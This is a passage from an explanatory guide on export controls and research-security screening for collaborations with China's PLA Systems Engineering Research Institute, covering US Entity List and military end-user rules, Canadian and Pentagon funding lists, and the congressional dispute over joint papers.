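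Joske recommended that Australia use the tracker to screen visa applicants and help decide research grants, but ASPI now describes it as unsuitable for profiling individuals. The later position fits the evidence better, since a university's rating is a poor guide to what any one student or researcher has done.

ASPI reports that some important government and university pages cited in the tracker disappeared after its 2019 launch. This may be the closest thing to a Chinese response, but ASPI doesn't establish why, and websites also lose pages in ordinary redesigns. ASPI has kept the broken links, with a note, because some were the last public evidence of details such as a university's clearance level. When a claim depends on a broken link, the screener should look for an archived copy and, if none exists, record that the claim can no longer be checked.

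## Which export controls and research-security rules apply

US export rules almost certainly treat the Systems Engineering Research Institute as a military end user, because it belongs to the PLA. For China, the military end-user rule covers only a set list of goods, software and technology, and open research mostly falls outside export controls. Rules on research funding rely on lists of named organizations. The institute is not named on the Pentagon's current list or the January 2024 version of Canada's, although Canada's includes its parent, the Academy of Military Sciences.

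### The Entity List

An exporter should check the Entity List first, because a listing often covers every item "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules for civilian and dual-use items. These items include US-made goods wherever they are, so a European laboratory that passes on an American instrument may also need a US licence.

Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the list. A majority of them can add a name, but removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote, according to the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025).

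There is no confirmed listing of the institute or of AMS as a whole. Either could still be listed, because the Bureau amends the list often and uses English names that may not match the ones on papers. A screener should search the list on the day of the transaction for the academy, the institute, its alias and its two laboratories.

Export restrictions may soon depend on ownership too. In September 2025 the Bureau issued a rule that would extend the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed parties together own 50% or more. An exporter who couldn't determine the ownership would have to resolve the question or get a licence. The Bureau suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until January 10, 2027. If the rule returns, it will matter most for subsidiaries of groups such as CETC.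 It would not extend restrictions from a listed unit to its parent.

### The military end-user rule

An export can require a licence even if the recipient isn't on any list. Section 744.21 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, applies when an exporter knows that a covered item is going to a Chinese military end user or is for a military end use. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by choosing not to check.

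The definition of a military end user covers "the national armed services" (army, navy, marines, air force and coast guard), the national police, government intelligence bodies, and any person or entity whose functions are intended to support military end uses. The institute's work on weapons systems fits the last category. The institute probably also falls under "the national armed services" because AMS is part of the armed forces, although AMS reports directly to the Central Military Commission and so doesn't belong to any single service. This is a fairly safe reading of the text, but there is no known official ruling on the institute.

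The institute's partners are harder to classify. A civilian university or AI firm is a military end user only if its functions are intended to support military end uses. Military end uses include building an item into a weapon and supporting a weapon's development, production, operation or repair. Selling a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force is strong evidence that a firm meets this test, but one joint paper on satellite networks is weak evidence.

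The Bureau also publishes a Military End-User List (*Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*). In August 2026, neither AMS nor the institute was on it, and most of its Chinese entries were aviation and aerospace businesses. Their absence doesn't mean they are exempt, because the list is not exhaustive for bodies inside China and exporters remain responsible for checking those that aren't listed. Chinese military end users located abroad are covered only if they are on the list.

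Until April 2020, the China rule depended on the item's intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) then added military end users, so a sale to the PLA could need a licence even if the stated purpose was civilian.

The rule for China still covers only the items in Supplement No. 2 to Part 744. They range from large shipments of depleted uranium in X-ray shielding to many ordinary computers and telecommunications products, which are closer to the institute's fields. For Russia and Belarus, the same section covers everything subject to the EAR. Licence applications for China face a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to persuade the Bureau to approve them. This also applies to items that already needed a licence for another reason.

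In July 2024 the Bureau proposed separate controls on "military-support end users" in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*. The August 2026 text of the Military End-User List still ties the licence requirement to Supplement No. 2. Exporters should use the current text, but first check whether a final rule has been issued.

Separate controls on advanced chips matter for the institute's possible partners among AI firms. Since November 19, 2026, chips in a data centre can need a licence if the centre supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, whether or not those companies have military ties (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

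### Published and fundamental research

Export controls apply to know-how as well as goods, but they exclude information already published without restrictions on further distribution. They also exclude technology or software that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The EAR define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

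Suppose a US engineer and a researcher at the institute write a paper on simulating communications networks. The published paper falls outside the EAR, as do the results they exchange while writing it, if they intend to publish them and are free to do so. The exclusion doesn't cover equipment, such as a network analyser that the engineer ships to Beijing for the experiments. It also doesn't cover source code that a company gave the engineer under a confidentiality agreement. Before sending either one, the engineer must check it against Supplement No. 2 and the general control list.

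The exclusion applies even when the co-author works for a body on the Entity List, because the list restricts only items subject to the EAR. For that reason, the law firm Akin Gump, in *Prominent Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences is Added to Export Control* (2021), advised US universities to assess whether any covered items were at risk of reaching the newly listed academy, including through researchers with dual appointments. It didn't tell them to end all joint work with the academy.

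### The medical equipment case

Akin Gump was responding to a December 2021 listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, which named the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, the medical arm of AMS, and 11 of its institutes. The Bureau said it listed them because they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including for "brain-control weaponry". The restrictions cover all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no licence exceptions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity list for Supporting Chinese, Iranian Militaries*.

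One of the 11 was the Institute of Medical Equipment, whose address is 106 Wandong Road, Tianjin, according to OpenSanctions' *Academy of Military Medical Sciences, Institute of Medical Equipment*. It may be the Tianjin body that possibly joined the Systems Engineering Research Institute, but neither the move nor a new name is confirmed, so the listing can't be counted as that institute's.

If the Tianjin body did move, one part of the Systems Engineering Research Institute could be under much stricter controls than the rest, and a search for the institute's name alone would miss this. Even a US-made desk chair needs a licence if it is going to the listed medical institute, but the military end-user rule wouldn't cover a chair going to the systems engineering institute.

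Searching by address can find what a name search misses. A paper or patent from after the 2017 reform that listed both 系统工程研究院 and the Wandong Road address would be good evidence of a move. Addresses can also have legal force. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added three addresses to the Entity List alongside 26 entities.

Names can differ between lists even without a reorganisation. The Military End-User List includes a laboratory at an "Institute of Pharmacology and Toxicology" in Beijing, without naming a parent body. The 2021 Entity List rule lists an "Institute of Toxicology and Pharmacology" under the medical academy. They are probably the same institute, but an exact search for one name would miss the other.

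### How partners differ

The Bureau has put some CETC institutes on the Entity List individually. It added the 52nd in December 2021 and the 43rd and 58th in August 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). None of these entries covers the 22nd, which partners with Harbin Engineering University.

CETC as a group is on a different list, the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, GovConExec reported after the June 2026 update. That listing does not itself prohibit exports, but the Bureau has treated an earlier Pentagon list as a red flag calling for extra checks under the military end-user rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026).

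The June update also added Alibaba and Baidu. Listed companies have consistently disputed their designations, and Tencent called its own "a mistake", according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. None of these listings is evidence of a link to the institute.

Universities also differ in when they were listed. Sichuan University and UESTC have been on the Entity List since 2012, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for them case by case, according to the University of Georgia's *Export Control* page. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the listing of Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University in 2020. Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern* dates the listing of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Beijing University of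 Posts and Telecommunications to December 2020. The Bureau added the University of Science and Technology of China in May 2024 (*Additions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024).

In the table, "check" means that the screener needs to search the current Entity List.

| Body | Entity List | Section 1286 list, July 2026 | Canada's list, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | No confirmed entry; check | No | Only through AMS |
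| AMS | No confirmed entry; check | No | Yes |
| Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Yes, presumption of denial | Yes | Yes |
| UESTC | Yes, case by case | Yes | Yes |
| Harbin Engineering University | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Check | Yes | No |
| Peking University | Check | No | No |

Peking University has a joint doctoral programme with AMS but appears on neither funding list, so a screener who relied only on those lists would miss the tie.

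### The Canadian and Pentagon funding lists

Canada's list affects federal research grants. Under the policy set out in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024), the federal granting councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation refuse an application if the project would advance a sensitive technology and a researcher on it is affiliated with a named organisation or receives money or in-kind support from one. A past joint paper is not in itself an affiliation. The list imposes no exclusions outside this policy, according to OpenSanctions' *Named Research Organizations* page.

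The January 2024 version includes the "Academy of Military Science" but has no entry for the institute. The institute's employees work for AMS, so the policy appears to cover them. However, the list isn't wholly consistent, because it gives the medical academy its own entry. An applicant with any connection to the institute should ask the granting council and check the latest version.

The Pentagon's Section 1286 list is named after a section of the 2019 defence authorisation act. Kharon, a risk-data company, counts 130 institutions on it in China, Russia and Iran. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities, and China's commerce ministry criticised the move. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, defended the list by saying that every institution on it had shown "problematic behavior" and that many were diverting US research funding, according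 to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*.

Since the start of fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution or uses that institution's equipment. The ban covers grants and contracts to universities and extends to their employees, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. It therefore applies to open research that export controls don't cover.

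The list does not include AMS, the institute or the institute's two laboratories. By its wording, the list bars a Pentagon-funded professor from working with Shanghai Jiao Tong University but not with the institute, even though the institute is part of the PLA. The Pentagon's reviewers can still object to a particular project as too risky.

The list includes the "Defense S&T Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering", and Canada's list has a similar entry. The laboratory belongs to NUDT and is not the institute's similarly named one.

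### The dispute over joint papers

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, criticised the Pentagon for letting such collaborations continue. The committee found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese organisations. More than 700 of them had partners affiliated with what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

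That category is broad. The committee's examples include the seven universities with deep defence roots, other universities that SASTIND helps run, designated defence laboratories, the body that runs China's nuclear weapons programme, and the genomics company BGI. Some of these categories overlap with those in the ASPI tracker, but the report's summary doesn't cite the tracker as the source of the count. The summary also doesn't mention the institute, so the figure of 700 can't support a claim about the institute's own collaborations.

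The count shows how common these partnerships were, but not how much military value China gained from them. The committee's case for restriction relies more on examples. In one, a Chinese government body credited a 12-year partnership with a US professor with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. The professor had also worked on Pentagon-funded research for more than a decade. In another, joint work on nitrogen with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory allegedly contributed to more powerful explosives. The committee also argued that openness is mostly one-sided, since China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers.

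The report gives an older example, Ruopeng Liu, a doctoral student in a Duke University laboratory that used US Air Force funding to build a prototype "invisibility cloak" against microwaves. Liu allegedly passed proprietary research to China. If he did, the case supports protecting unpublished work more than it supports banning joint papers, because the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover information that a university keeps proprietary.

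Some Pentagon officials disagreed, saying fundamental research should stay open if it is neither controlled nor classified. This has been US policy since 1985, when President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 made classification the main way to restrict federally funded fundamental research. Universities and scientists who defend the policy argue that the PLA can read a published result no matter who wrote it, and that a ban would cut American researchers off from capable colleagues and from knowledge of China's progress.

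That argument works best for a finished paper and less well for a long partnership, in which people also share methods, failed approaches and practical skills that are never published. It is also weaker for the institute than for a civilian university, because a co-author at the institute already works for the military.

The Pentagon accepted part of the committee's case. In a memo dated December 9, 2025, Michael ordered damage assessments of selected cases, to begin within 45 days. According to the House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (2026), the department also barred fundamental research awards to companies on the Section 1260H list. It planned automated vetting where practical and set up a shared repository of risk reviews, which addresses the committee's complaint that Pentagon offices didn't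 share assessments even when they were reviewing the same person.

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed going further with the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with entities that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a national security risk. It would also deny Pentagon funding to universities that partner with such entities.

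Both the Pentagon's measures and Moolenaar's bill work mainly through federal funding, so a privately funded US researcher who writes an open paper with someone at the institute faces fewer barriers. *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, identified US collaborations with more than 50 PLA-affiliated research institutes and noted that US policy stopped short of prohibiting such collaborations.
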